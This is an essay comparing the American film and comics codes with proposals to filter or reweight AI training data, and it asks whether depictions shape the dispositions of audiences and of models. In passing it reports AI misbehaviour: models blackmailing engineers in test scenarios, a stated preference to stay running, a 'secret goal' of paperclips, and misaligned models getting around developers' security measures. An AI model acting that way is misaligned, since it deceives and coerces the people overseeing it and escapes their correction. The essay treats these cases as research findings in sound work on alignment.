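# Lessons from historical content codes for filtering AI training data

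## What content codes and training-data filters have in common

A content code is a written set of rules on what a medium may depict, together with a body that enforces them. American film studios, comic-book publishers and broadcasters all worked under such codes for decades in the twentieth century. Comic-book publishers adopted theirs in 1954, after the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham attacked comics in his book *Seduction of the Innocent* and Congress held hearings. They formed a trade association, which set up the Comics Code Authority to review their comics. Among other things, the code required comics to portray authority figures and institutions positively, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Comic Book Alignment* (2023). A publisher with a story about a crooked police chief could rewrite the character or publish without the Authority's seal,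 but most newsstands and shops would not stock a comic without it.

The rule makes sense only if children who keep reading about crooked policemen come to think less of real ones and behave accordingly. Some AI researchers now hold a similar view of AI systems. The systems behind chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of that text, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to research papers, describes AIs that lie to people, grab power or refuse to be switched off. When a real system acts like this, against what its developers and users intend, researchers call it misalignment. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because they were trained on text in which AIs do. Researchers who take it seriously propose removing such text, making it rarer, or outnumbering it with stories of AIs that behave well.

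### How developers train a language model, and where a filter acts

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict how documents continue, using a very large collection of them called the corpus. Predicting text well requires modeling the people in it as well as the grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what sort of man he is. Across the whole corpus, it learns to represent a great many such characters, some of them AIs.

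The next stage, midtraining, is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent by training it on example conversations, pairs of answers where one is better than the other, and tasks that reward good results.

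*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI was trained. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), midtraining used 100 billion, and a further stage on long documents used 50 or 100 billion. For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. So a model has gone through nearly all of its text before anyone trains it to be an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for how likely the model is at that point to act well or badly when a prompt tells it that it is an AI.

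Filtering happens before any of this, when the developer removes documents from the corpus so that the model never trains on them. Developers already select training data routinely. The Olmo team, for example, gathered 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it, giving extra weight to higher-quality documents. The new proposals would also select documents by how they portray AI. Tice and colleagues used a two-stage blocklist, with one stage for discussion of AI in general and the other for negative mentions of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. The team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of documents that had passed, which kept the corpus the same size.

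Reweighting leaves documents in the corpus but changes how often the model trains on each kind. Upsampling raises the frequency and down-weighting lowers it. If the corpus has too little of what a developer wants, another model can write more, in what researchers call synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million of them, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Some showed AIs behaving well and others showed them behaving badly, and the team added one kind or the other to a model's training text until it made up about one percent. A developer can do this in pretraining, midtraining or both.

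### Three premises

The arguments for content codes and for training-data filters have the same form. Here, "disposition" means a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations.

1. Depictions shape dispositions, in the people who see them or in the models that train on them.
2. Restricting depictions therefore improves dispositions.
3. The gain exceeds the cost.

The second premise does not follow from the first as easily as its "therefore" suggests. Stories could influence behaviour without a ban doing any good, because the audience may learn the same lesson elsewhere, or because stories about wrongdoing also teach people to recognise it. The third premise requires some way of weighing what is lost. Part of the loss is overblocking, the removal of harmless or useful material by a rule aimed at something else. For example, a blocklist for talk about AI can remove serious news reports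 along with stories about killer robots. Another part, which is harder to measure, is the risk of capture, in which the body that writes and runs the rules is taken over by interests it was never meant to serve.

In April 2023, Fortnow compared AI alignment with the Comics Code. He had started reading comics in the 1970s, found them mostly bland, and given them up by high school. In college in the 1980s, a friend brought him back with series such as *Watchmen*, which had dropped the code and its seal. He inferred that enforcing a set of values on a language model will likewise produce "blander, less interesting output". He did not reject alignment, but he thought people should know about this loss. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity replied that comics for a more mature audience had never needed the seal, and quoted Stan Lee, the Marvel writer and editor, as saying that he didn't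 think he would have done his stories any differently without a code.

The evidence on both sides is thin, since it consists of one man's taste and another man's recollection. Fortnow also compares the model to a comic-book writer, whose output the code constrains, so the natural worry is blandness. But when a developer filters a training corpus, the model is more like the reader. The worries then are that the reader ends up ignorant of something useful, or that the comics weren't causing the problem in the first place.

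### Who wants to filter, and why

The idea circulated for some time before anyone tested it at scale. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* (Dearnaley, 2026), the researcher Beren Millidge argued in May 2023 for removing alignment and machine-learning research from the training data, and Dearnaley suggested in January 2024 that developers train on fiction about exemplary AIs.

In March 2025, Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, the essay that brought the worry to a wider audience. Turner claimed that a powerful model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals if it learns to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals. Turner wanted someone to build a dataset, measure existing models with it, and then compare remedies at small scale, including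 filtering and giving extra weight to positive material. A company would try the remedies on a large model only if the early results were encouraging. Later, in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still called the problem "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was likely real.

Turner had become suspicious because the failures of real models look so much like those people had described online beforehand. That could mean that the writers foresaw correctly, that researchers find only what they are looking for, or that the writing helped cause the failures. One episode favours the last explanation. An early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes answered as if it were inside a published experiment on deceptive AI, and even mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company the experimenters had made up. According to Transformer, Anthropic's explanation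 is that the model had probably trained on the experiment's public transcripts.

Another piece of Turner's evidence is weaker than it looks. Influence functions, which estimate the training documents that contributed most to a given output, were applied to a model that expressed a preference to remain functional, and they identified a script featuring HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen, commenting under TurnTrout's essay, noted that the next document on the list was about a man dying of thirst who stares at a snake, with no AI in it. If the model can learn about self-preservation from that document, removing HAL may achieve little. This is a problem for the second premise but not the first.

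Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and security, wants to filter for a different reason. He would remove discussion of the security measures that developers use against their own models. A misaligned model would then have to work out for itself how to get around them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. This filter targets what a model knows, so it would make sense even if stories had no effect on a model's character.

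The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a sceptical piece about the idea in June 2025, but by October Alexander was less sceptical and had given a $5,000 grant to a project that writes stories about good AIs. In 2026 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, a leading developer, complained that many fictional AIs are bad role models and proposed adding stories of admirable ones to the training data. In May Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that they had done so. Anthropic's models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios, and the team thought the models fell back on expectations about AIs that they had most likely learned from science fiction. In November Finn complained in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) that people have given their models thousands of scary stories about AI.

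Most of these people want to add text. Tice and colleagues explicitly prefer adding text to trying to remove everything objectionable, because it had a much larger effect in their tests. The LessWrong forum's topic page, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, treats filtering and adding as two halves of one strategy, but acknowledges that thorough filtering is hard to do without hurting a model's abilities. In 2026, contributors to the forum were still asking the leading developers to remove AI-safety discussion and stories about hostile AI in bulk, which goes further than the experiment they rely on.

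### Where audiences and models differ

A reader bored by comics made under the Comics Code could stop reading, as Fortnow did, or find a comic without the seal. A model in training can do neither, because it trains on what the developer supplies, in the amounts the developer sets. A filter therefore reaches its entire audience, which no content code ever did. The model's lack of choice also makes cause and effect easier to separate. If boys who read violent comics get into more fights, the comics may have made them violent, or violent boys may like violent comics. The second explanation can't apply to a model, because it doesn't choose its training data. The developer's control weakens once training ends, since a model in use also takes in whatever its users paste or a web search returns. Turner allows that such text might push a model towards stereotypes about AI, but doubts that it has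 as strong an effect as training does.

The Comics Code limited which stories were published, because a publisher without the seal lost most places to sell. A developer who drops a novel from the training data doesn't stop its author from publishing or bookshops from selling it. Most of the free-speech case against content codes therefore doesn't apply to filters. Any harm falls instead on the people who use the model, which may know less than it could.

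Authors still face some pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, asked Turner for a prominent statement that people should keep writing about misaligned AI. Kokotajlo expected others to use the idea that such writing does harm as "a sort of cheap rhetorical cudgel" against those who warn of misaligned AI. Turner at first declined, saying that whether such text does harm is an empirical question. He then added a disclaimer that the problem should be addressed in AI training and that self-censorship would have almost no effect among trillions of tokens. Another commenter, Martin Randall, probably had the better argument. If training on raw human text can produce misaligned AIs, people need to know, and nobody can tell them without writing about misaligned AIs. Even so, a later commenter on the same essay urged website owners to block the programs that collect such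 discussions for training.

Claims about what the codes did to their audiences have to rest on indirect evidence, because nobody could compare the 1950s with and without a comics code, but a developer can train two models and compare them. Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), varying only the text about AI, and the model trained on the filtered corpus chose misaligned actions less often. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or around $40,000 per model at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for their own work. At that price, a developer could afford to test the first two premises directly.

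This kind of result is established only for the model size and test used. The test here had 4,174 questions with two answers each, and the leading commercial models are much larger than the model tested. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, so a second copy for comparison soon becomes expensive.

Finally, a model is trained on text about AIs like itself. A boy reading a gangster comic has no particular reason to think he is a gangster, whereas post-training teaches a model early on that it is playing an AI. Marks and colleagues argue that the model then draws on the AIs in its training data. When someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example from writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training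 encouraged that goal. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin's responses, yet it answered in German when prompted to respond as Pangolin.

Descriptions do not shape the conduct of human audiences as directly, so evidence that comics did little to children would not show that stories about AI do little to models. It is less certain that a filter can be narrow, removing wicked AIs and leaving ordinary crime fiction alone. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and Marks and colleagues take such slips as a sign that the assistant character also draws on human characters. A filter aimed at AI characters would leave all the human liars and schemers in the corpus.

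## How the American film and comics codes worked

No law required American film studios or comic-book publishers to follow their industry's code. Trade associations wrote the codes, mostly to keep governments from imposing their own, and in both industries the first attempt had little effect. The later codes worked because companies that ignored them could no longer get their products to most of the public.

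### Hollywood before 1934

In 1915 the US Supreme Court allowed states to censor films. Seven states and many towns and cities did so in the 1920s. According to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, places with an official censor accounted for more than 60 percent of the industry's domestic sales and almost its whole foreign market. In 1922 the leading companies founded a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Will Hays, the Postmaster General, to run it. The association dealt with film content, but its main worry, according to the history that accompanies its archive at Flinders University Library, was that antitrust law would break up the companies that made, distributed and showed films.

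In 1927 the association published a list called the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls". A committee under Irving Thalberg, the head of production at MGM, compiled it from what state and foreign censors already cut. The list, reproduced in Digital History's *Film Censorship*, contains eleven things that members' films must never show and 25 that need care, from the use of the flag to surgical operations. Jason Joy's office in Hollywood advised studios on the list but could not enforce it. His best argument was that following the advice saved studios the cost of filming scenes they would later have to throw away.

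The arrival of sound strengthened this argument. A local censor could cut a scene from a silent film, but cutting an early sound print put the voices out of sync with the picture. Studios therefore wanted firmer guidance before filming. Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade-paper publisher, recruited the Jesuit Daniel Lord to write a code that started from moral principles. Thalberg wrote a competing draft, in which he argued that films exist to entertain and that people overrate their moral influence.

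The Production Code of 31 March 1930 was a compromise. Lord supplied three general principles, one of them that no picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it". A longer list of particular rules followed, much of it familiar from 1927. The text did not explain how the principles related to the rules, and the studios and Joy's office argued about that for the next three years.

Studios did not have to submit their scripts, and each company was responsible for making changes to its own films. If a company disagreed with Joy, a jury of production heads from the member studios made the final decision, and any of them might later need a favourable ruling on their own films. In December 1932 the jury accepted the argument that the quality of Hemingway's novel excused a breach of the Code in *A Farewell to Arms*.

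Historians disagree about how weak enforcement was before 1934. American Heritage (1997) gives the usual account, in which the Code "got teeth" only that year. Maltby thinks the industry promoted this story because its reform looked more impressive if its earlier conduct had been dreadful. He points out that the association made script submission compulsory in September 1931 and stopped its members from making more gangster films. Howard Hughes had to rework *Scarface* four times before it passed. The Code had also reduced official censors' cuts by 30 to 50 percent, even though the censors were getting stricter.

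The fall in cuts is good evidence that the early Code had some effect. But Joy complained in September 1932 that, of the 111 films then in production, 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex. And when studios later tried to reissue films from the early 1930s, the association rejected many of them. The standard must have risen in between, even if more gradually than in the usual account.

### The seal, the fine and the theatres

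By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation of films, and in 1934 Catholic bishops threatened a boycott. On 13 June 1934 the association's board abolished the jury. It renamed Joy's old office the Production Code Administration, gave it more staff, and put Joseph Breen in charge. Studios could now appeal Breen's rulings only to the board. Each approved film received a certificate, usually called the seal, which appeared on every print. The member companies agreed not to distribute or release any film without one.

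The bishops' committee also wanted a fine, and in July the board agreed to one of $25,000. Maltby calls it "window dressing", though many people later believed it was what enforced the Code. Nobody ever tried to collect the fine. Doing so would probably have broken antitrust law, since a group of competitors would have been punishing another for what it sold.

The studios' hold on theatres mattered far more. Several of the major companies owned theatre chains, including many of the big-city "first-run" theatres where new films opened, and Maltby reports that these brought in 70 percent of revenues. Independent theatres depended on the same companies for their films and often had to buy them in blocks. Producers gained little by staying outside the association, because they still had to submit a film to Breen if they wanted a member company to distribute it.

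A foreword the association added to the Code in December 1944 calls the arrangement "purely voluntary", but it also says that all the major companies and 99 percent of the others used Breen's office. David Hayes's *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* (2009), an online edition that collates the successive versions of the Code, reprints the foreword.

### One film from script to seal

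Film Daily (1945) printed the review procedure in its trade year book. A studio could ask for advice on a story before it had a script. It then submitted the script in confidence, and Breen's staff told it where the script broke the Code and where others were likely to object. The studio also submitted the finished film before the negative went to the laboratory for printing. If the office found a violation, the studio could not release the film until it had made the changes or won an appeal.

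*Double Indemnity*, in which an insurance salesman and a client's wife murder her husband for the insurance money, was released nine years after it was first submitted. TCM's *Double Indemnity* reports that Louis B. Mayer of MGM submitted James M. Cain's story in 1935, and that Breen replied that it violated the Code and that his office would almost certainly have to reject a film of it. Warner Bros. and Columbia got copies of the letter the same year, so his opinion warned off three studios. Cain could still sell the story in print, where the Code did not apply, and Internet Archive's *The Public Domain and the Rise of the Hays Code* notes that it ran as a serial in *Liberty* magazine in 1936.

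Paramount received its own copy of the letter in March 1943 and went ahead anyway. In September Breen read a partial script by the director, Billy Wilder, and the novelist Raymond Chandler, and found it acceptable except for some details. The towel that Barbara Stanwyck's character wears in her first scene had to reach below her knees. He also wanted the film to fade out after the killers take the body from the car, because the scene showed too much about how to get rid of a corpse. By then the story had a new ending in which the lovers, who survive their last meeting in the book, shoot each other. This suited the rule that crime must not pay.

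Wilder shot the film between 27 September and 24 November. He also shot an alternative ending in which the salesman goes to the gas chamber. Breen had already warned Paramount about this sequence, and in December he called it unduly gruesome and predicted that official censors would cut it. The execution does not appear in the released film. According to later accounts that TCM cites, Wilder dropped the scene after previews because it did not fit his idea of the film, so the Code may not explain the cut.

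Breen could formally refuse only the finished film. He had to comment on scripts within 72 hours, but his comments were advice, however fierce his letters sounded. Writers knew this and left in lines they expected to lose, hoping to trade them for others. Studios still took most of the advice, because a refusal would come after they had spent the whole budget.

Studios also got useful advice from Breen's letters. In August 1939 Breen wrote to Columbia about the script of *His Girl Friday*. He asked the studio to remove the word "lousy", warned that British censors would not accept an insane character, and suggested filming a spare shot in case some states cut the one of the gallows. Five days later he settled everything in a meeting with the producer and the director.

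### What changed on the screen

In August 1934 Breen told Hays that he had never seen so large a share of acceptable scripts. This was largely because studios had stopped sending him doubtful ones. They were also making more films from literary classics and historical biographies, and Shirley Temple was the biggest box-office star from 1934 to 1938. The Code was not the only cause of these changes. The association insisted, correctly in Maltby's view, that studios had planned the season's classics well before the summer of 1934, and the success of *Little Women* in late 1933 had already shown that such films could make money.

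In September 1939, after five years of strict enforcement, Breen estimated that crime stories made up 53 percent of all films in production. The Code was meant to restrict how films presented crime, not to remove it from the screen. Studios had also found a way around the ban on gangster films by making the hero a federal agent who chases gangsters.

### Comics: a code that failed and a code that worked

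Comic-book publishers adopted their first code in July 1948, and its failure is the best evidence that rules and a seal are not enough. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) describes what happened. Only 12 major publishers joined the association that ran the code, and they produced about a third of all comic books. Some large publishers of harmless comics stayed out, so parents could learn nothing from a missing seal. Members began to resign. By 1950 the association had stopped reviewing comics, but the remaining members kept printing "Conforms to the Comics Code" on their covers. The senators found the seal on some of the crime and horror comics that had alarmed them.

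The comics industry grew from about 270 titles in 1948 to 676 in the spring of 1954. Crime and horror comics made up roughly a fifth of the output, or more than 30 million copies a month. After Wertham's book revived the issue, a Senate subcommittee held three days of hearings on them in New York in April and June 1954. Its members said they had no plan for censorship, but they warned in their report the following March that if the industry failed to regulate itself, "other ways and means" would be found.

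In October 1954, before the report came out, publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America and adopted the Comics Code, which had 41 provisions, compared with six in the 1948 code. The association appointed Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, to administer the code. His reviewers inspected each comic before it went to the printer.

This time the companies that delivered comics backed the code. Thirteen national distributors arranged shipments from the printers to about 950 independent local wholesalers, who bundled the comics with other magazines and sent them to newsstands and shops. Samuel Black, in his *Testimony* to the senators (1954), spoke for one of seven wholesalers' associations, which had about 270 members in 21 states. According to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Tales from the Code* (2012), most distributors refused comics without the seal, while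 the media historian Amy Kiste Nyberg describes the wholesalers as the code's enforcers. The difference mattered little to publishers, who needed both distributors and wholesalers to get a comic into shops.

The economics of comics made a refusal very hard to survive. The smallest practical print run was about 300,000 copies, or only three for each newsdealer in the country. According to the Senate report, the average publisher had to sell around 65 percent of the copies printed to break even, which for a run that size meant 195,000 sales at ten cents each. Nobody could sell that many without the wholesalers. The seal also made enforcement easy, since a wholesaler could check the cover instead of reading and judging the comic.

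William Gaines, whose company EC published some of the best-known horror comics, at first refused to join the association. He gave in because, as Nyberg reports, wholesalers handled only approved comics, with exceptions for Dell and Classics Illustrated. A year later he fell out with the association and resigned. He closed his comic-book business and concentrated on *Mad*, which did not need the seal because he published it as a magazine.

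The first approved comics went on sale at the end of December 1954, with less violence and, according to a *New York Times* headline, more clothing on the heroines. David Hajdu's history *The Ten-Cent Plague* (2008) puts the number of titles in 1956 at about 250, more than 60 percent below the Senate's count for 1954.

The Comics Code cannot explain all of that fall. It banned horror comics but only restricted crime comics. Even if every crime and horror title had disappeared, and they made up a fifth of titles as they did of copies, that would account for only about a third of the loss. The code's other provisions must have ended some other titles, but Nyberg also mentions distribution problems and the loss of readers to television. The change in the surviving comics' content is easier to attribute to the code, because reviewers checked every issue against it.

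### Other routes to the audience

In July 1938 the Justice Department brought the antitrust case that Hays's association had always feared. It sued the major film companies and alleged, among other things, that they used the Production Code to control the whole industry and hold back competitors. The association responded in 1939 by separating Breen's rulings under the Code from his other advice. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, and over the following years they had to give up their theatre chains. A theatre that no longer belonged to a studio could show a film without a seal if the owner thought it would sell tickets.

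Four years later, in *Burstyn v. Wilson*, the Court held that New York could not ban Roberto Rossellini's film *The Miracle* as sacrilegious, because the First Amendment protects films. This reversed its 1915 position. As official censors gradually lost their powers, studios had much less need for a code office to help them avoid cuts.

Audiences were shrinking as well. The Code's foreword put American cinema admissions at more than 85 million a week in 1944, and a revised version put them at more than 75 million in 1949, when few homes had a television. As television spread, it offered families free entertainment and gave studios a commercial reason to make films that television would not show. The 1949 foreword also changed the stated share of smaller companies using Breen's office from 99 percent to "the great majority."

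In 1953 the director Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy, after Breen's office had refused it a seal over words such as "virgin" and its light treatment of an attempted seduction. The film did well. In 1955 Preminger released another film without a seal, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, whose hero is a heroin addict. The association rewrote the Code in December 1956 and allowed films about drugs under certain conditions. David Hayes's edition records that it had banned the subject in 1930, allowed it with restrictions in 1946 and banned it again in 1951. The association revised the Code much more heavily in 1966 and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. Lord had argued for a single strict standard because theatres admit everybody, and ratings dealt with this by limiting who could come in.

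The Comics Code lasted longer than the film code. In 1970 Marvel asked to publish a Spider-Man story about drug abuse, and the association refused. The request nevertheless led it to review the code, and a revised version took effect on 1 February 1971. It lifted the ban on horror comics and relaxed the rules on crime and sex. Marvel published the Spider-Man issues without the seal but promised not to do so again, evidently because it did not want to keep risking that wholesalers would refuse its comics.

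That changed with the growth of shops that sold only comics. Specialist distributors filled these shops' orders without going through the wholesalers. Neither the distributors nor the shops cared about the seal, so new publishers could sell comics for adults. By the late 1970s only four publishers were active in the association, and some of them later created separate lines for the specialist shops and did not submit those comics for review.

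The association began another revision in 1982, partly because it was running out of printed copies of the old code. DC, the publisher of Superman, called the 1971 version an embarrassment and considered dropping the seal. The new code, finished in 1989, had broad principles for the public and detailed guidelines that the association kept secret. The association had fewer and fewer comics to review, as comics were disappearing from ordinary shops.

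Marvel left the code in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. In January 2011 DC announced that it was leaving, and Archie, the last publisher to use the seal, soon followed. Paul Gravett's *Seal of Approval* compares Superman covers from 1955 and 2011 and shows that the seal had become tiny. As the association dissolved, it gave the seal's rights to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, a charity that defends comics against censorship.

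### Distribution, public opinion and training data

An alternative explanation is that the industries did what the public wanted, since protest was loud in 1934 and 1954 and had faded by the time the codes weakened. This is probably partly true, and it may better explain the content of the rules. For instance, the 1971 revision relaxed the Comics Code while the wholesalers were still enforcing it.

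Public opinion is a weaker explanation for who obeyed. Many people were angry about comics in 1948, and some towns banned the sale of crime comics to minors, but that year's code still collapsed. Gaines despised the Comics Code but joined because he had no other way to reach newsstands. Thirty years later, publishers who shared his views could ignore it and sell to specialist shops.

A developer that filters its training corpus doesn't need a seal or wholesalers to enforce the filter, because a model in pretraining can't get the removed text any other way. Nobody negotiates over individual documents either. Breen's staff negotiated details such as the length of a towel, while Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that removed every document it flagged.

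But this control covers only the developer's own models. The Production Code covered nearly every studio, so a studio that followed it had little reason to worry about losing customers to one that didn't. A developer's filter doesn't restrict its competitors, who can train on the documents it removed. To reach as far as the Comics Code did, a filter would need other companies to enforce it as the wholesalers did, such as cloud companies that refused to host models trained without it.

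## Whether the film and comics codes changed their audiences

Critics of films and comics wanted cleaner content only as a means to better-behaved audiences. A code could succeed completely in cleaning up the content without changing the audience, so its effects on each are separate questions.

The codes did change the comics and films themselves. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's article *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) blames the Comics Code for all but destroying horror, crime and adventure comics. The Fund opposes censorship and may overstate the damage, but the direction of the change is hardly in doubt. For films there is at least a good baseline from before the strict enforcement of 1934. Kellogg's *Minds Made by the Movies*, a magazine article of May 1933, reports that Edgar Dale of Ohio State University counted 406 crimes and 43 attempted crimes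 in 115 films. Dale also traced 62 crimes through 40 films and found that 15 went wholly unpunished. Repeating the count on films from the late 1930s would give a fair idea of how much the film code changed.

Nobody seems to have measured how an audience behaved before and after either code took effect. Crime statistics are a poor substitute because other major changes happened around the same time. Prohibition ended in December 1933, six months before Breen took charge, and the country was in the middle of the Depression. Television was spreading through American homes when the Comics Code arrived. There was also no comparable audience outside the codes, so the case for them has to rest on evidence that uncensored films and comics were doing harm.

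### The Payne Fund studies

Hays's association adopted the Production Code in March 1930, before most of this evidence existed. The Payne Fund studies, the main body of research on films and children, reached the public in 1932 and 1933, in time for the campaign that led to stricter enforcement. Charters's *A Technique for Studying a Social Problem* describes how the project began. In 1928 W. H. Short, who ran a council of prominent people worried about the harm films were doing, asked Charters about getting accurate data. The Payne Fund, a private foundation, paid for twelve projects, which academics at several universities carried out between 1929 and 1932. The sponsors evidently expected evidence that films were harmful, but several researchers reported results that cannot have helped the sponsors' case.

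The cleanest experiments tested one film at a time. Peterson and Thurstone, in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, gave schoolchildren in small Illinois towns a questionnaire, arranged for them to see a film some days or weeks later, and repeated the questionnaire after the film, usually the next morning. In Geneva, 117 pupils scored an average of 6.57 on a scale of roughly 0 to 12, where a higher number meant more hostility to Chinese people. After *Son of the Gods*, a film with an admirable Chinese father, the average was 5.26. Five months later, 62 percent of the change remained. After nineteen months, 60 percent of the change remained among the smaller group of pupils Peterson and Thurstone could still reach.

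Films could do lasting harm in the same way. *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorifies the Ku Klux Klan, made children in Crystal Lake much more hostile to Black people, and 62 percent of that effect remained five months later. Crystal Lake had no Black residents, and the school superintendent thought very few of the children had ever known or even seen a Black person.

Films about crime and vice, which were the Code's main business, gave more mixed results:

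| Film | Subject | Change in the children's attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| *Street of Chance* | a likeable gambler | judged gambling more harshly |
| *Hide Out* | a college bootlegger | none measurable |
| *Alibi* | a woman who thinks the police persecute crooks | none measurable |
| *The Criminal Code* | the punishment of criminals | more lenient, with 78 percent of the change left after nine months |

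Censors in a big city had barred *Alibi* as antisocial, but the views of 352 pupils who watched it changed little. *Street of Chance* put children off gambling, though a censor who objected to attractive gamblers would have removed it. *The Criminal Code* did change opinions, but it influenced college students almost as much as schoolchildren, which is some evidence against the idea that the young are especially impressionable.

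Every child in these experiments saw the film, so there was no untreated group to show how scores would have changed without it. This matters little for the immediate changes, which were measured over days or weeks, but more for the later ones. In Paxton, *All Quiet on the Western Front* turned pupils against war, but eight months later they were more favourable to war than before the film. Peterson and Thurstone suspected that some other propaganda had reached the children but could not identify it.

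Shuttleworth points out a more basic problem in *Measuring the Influence of Motion-Picture Attendance on Conduct and Attitudes*. People complained about the general run of films, and we learn little about that complaint by testing one film chosen for its likely effect. Shuttleworth and Mark May instead picked 516 children who went to the cinema often and 543 who seldom went, from a pool of nearly 6,000. They matched the two groups for sex, age, school grade, intelligence and home background, and compared them on tests of conduct and attitude.

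The frequent filmgoers generally did worse. They had lower marks, cooperated less and were less honest at school, though they were just as honest outside it. Shuttleworth and May sorted the differences into 37 tendencies. They could trace only four directly to films, and thought that 24 might partly reflect the kind of child who likes going to the cinema. Shuttleworth's examples of effects traceable to films are all beliefs about the world. For instance, frequent filmgoers were more likely to think that most policemen mistreat suspects and that few criminals escape punishment. The second belief is more or less what the Code's supporters wanted films to teach.

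This study came closest to testing whether frequent filmgoing damages character. It found little evidence of damage but could not rule it out. Shuttleworth thought that heavy filmgoing probably aggravated the traits that drew children to the cinema, but he could not tell how much of the difference between frequent and infrequent filmgoers was due to the films and how much to those existing traits.

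Herbert Blumer, a sociologist in Chicago, simply asked people what films had done to them. They said they copied clothes, mannerisms and ways of making love. Kellogg reports that of 110 young men in a prison, 49 percent said films had first made them want to carry a gun, and 28 percent said films had first made them want to pull off a hold-up. Prisoners also described techniques they had learned from gangster films, such as forcing a door or using a glass cutter.

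These accounts are good evidence that films taught some burglars how to burgle, but much weaker evidence that films made anyone a burglar, because a man in prison has an obvious reason to blame something other than himself. Blumer, in *Movies and Conduct*, considered the accounts reliable because people who wrote independently agreed on the main points. But he called his study exploratory and said he had not tried to compare films with other influences.

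Another Payne Fund project was meant to examine delinquency in a whole neighbourhood. Paul Cressey of New York University and his team surveyed 2,400 teenagers in East Harlem, where boys of 12 to 16 went to the cinema about 83 times a year. Rabin (2015) recounts in *The Normals, the Questionables, and the Delinquents* that Cressey never finished the study. Dorothy Reed, a doctoral student at Columbia, studied 640 girls in the same neighbourhood and classed them as normal, questionable or delinquent. She wanted to show a link between commercial entertainment and delinquency, but all three groups had similar filmgoing habits.

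Cressey's project had grown out of research on a local Boys' Club, which offered wholesome activities to keep boys out of trouble. Its members broke the law significantly more often than boys who did not belong. The club may have attracted boys who were already in trouble, rather than teaching them crime, as the reasoning many people applied to films would imply. The same could be true of cinemas.

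### How the findings reached the public

Few parents read the research volumes. They were more likely to learn about the findings from magazines or from a popular book, *Our Movie Made Children* (Forman, 1933), whose chapter titles include "The path to delinquency" and "Movie-made criminals".

Kellogg told readers that five hundred children who saw *The Valiant*, a film against capital punishment, "promptly reacted against the death sentence", but Peterson and Thurstone had measured a change of only 0.05 on their scale and concluded that it was not statistically significant. Kellogg's summary of the attitude experiments also left out *Alibi* and *Hide Out*, which had no measurable effect, and *Street of Chance*, which had a beneficial one. Readers would have thought that every film tested had pushed children toward its message.

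The film industry favoured a sceptical reading of the findings on moral influence. *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (Hays, 1955) quotes a critic's judgement that they are "inconsistent and tend to be negative", though Hays admitted that this was a stronger claim than he had ever cared to make.

Cressey probably gave the fairest assessment when he returned to the subject in 1938, in *The Motion Picture Experience as Modified by Social Background and Personality*. He accepted that boys already inclined to crime had sometimes used methods they saw in films. But nobody had shown that films caused their crimes, and he complained that both sides in the public argument kept treating the research as if it had tried to show this. He thought films contributed mostly to children's attitudes and information rather than to their conduct, and mainly on subjects where they had no better source. That fits Crystal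 Lake very well, but it gives much less support to a code meant to protect a whole nation's morals.

### Wertham's patients

The evidence against comics was worse. Fredric Wertham based *Seduction of the Innocent* largely on cases of children he and his colleagues had treated, and gave no references that would let a reader check it. After his papers became widely available at the Library of Congress in 2010, Carol Tilley, who taught librarianship at the University of Illinois, searched them for letters from librarians and noticed that his case notes did not match the book. In a 2012 article, which SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes, she concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

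The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes the case of Carlisle, a 15-year-old who told Wertham that a crime comic was instructive about burglaries and hold-ups. In Wertham's book, Carlisle's remarks appear to come from five different boys. Wertham also left out Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery from films too.

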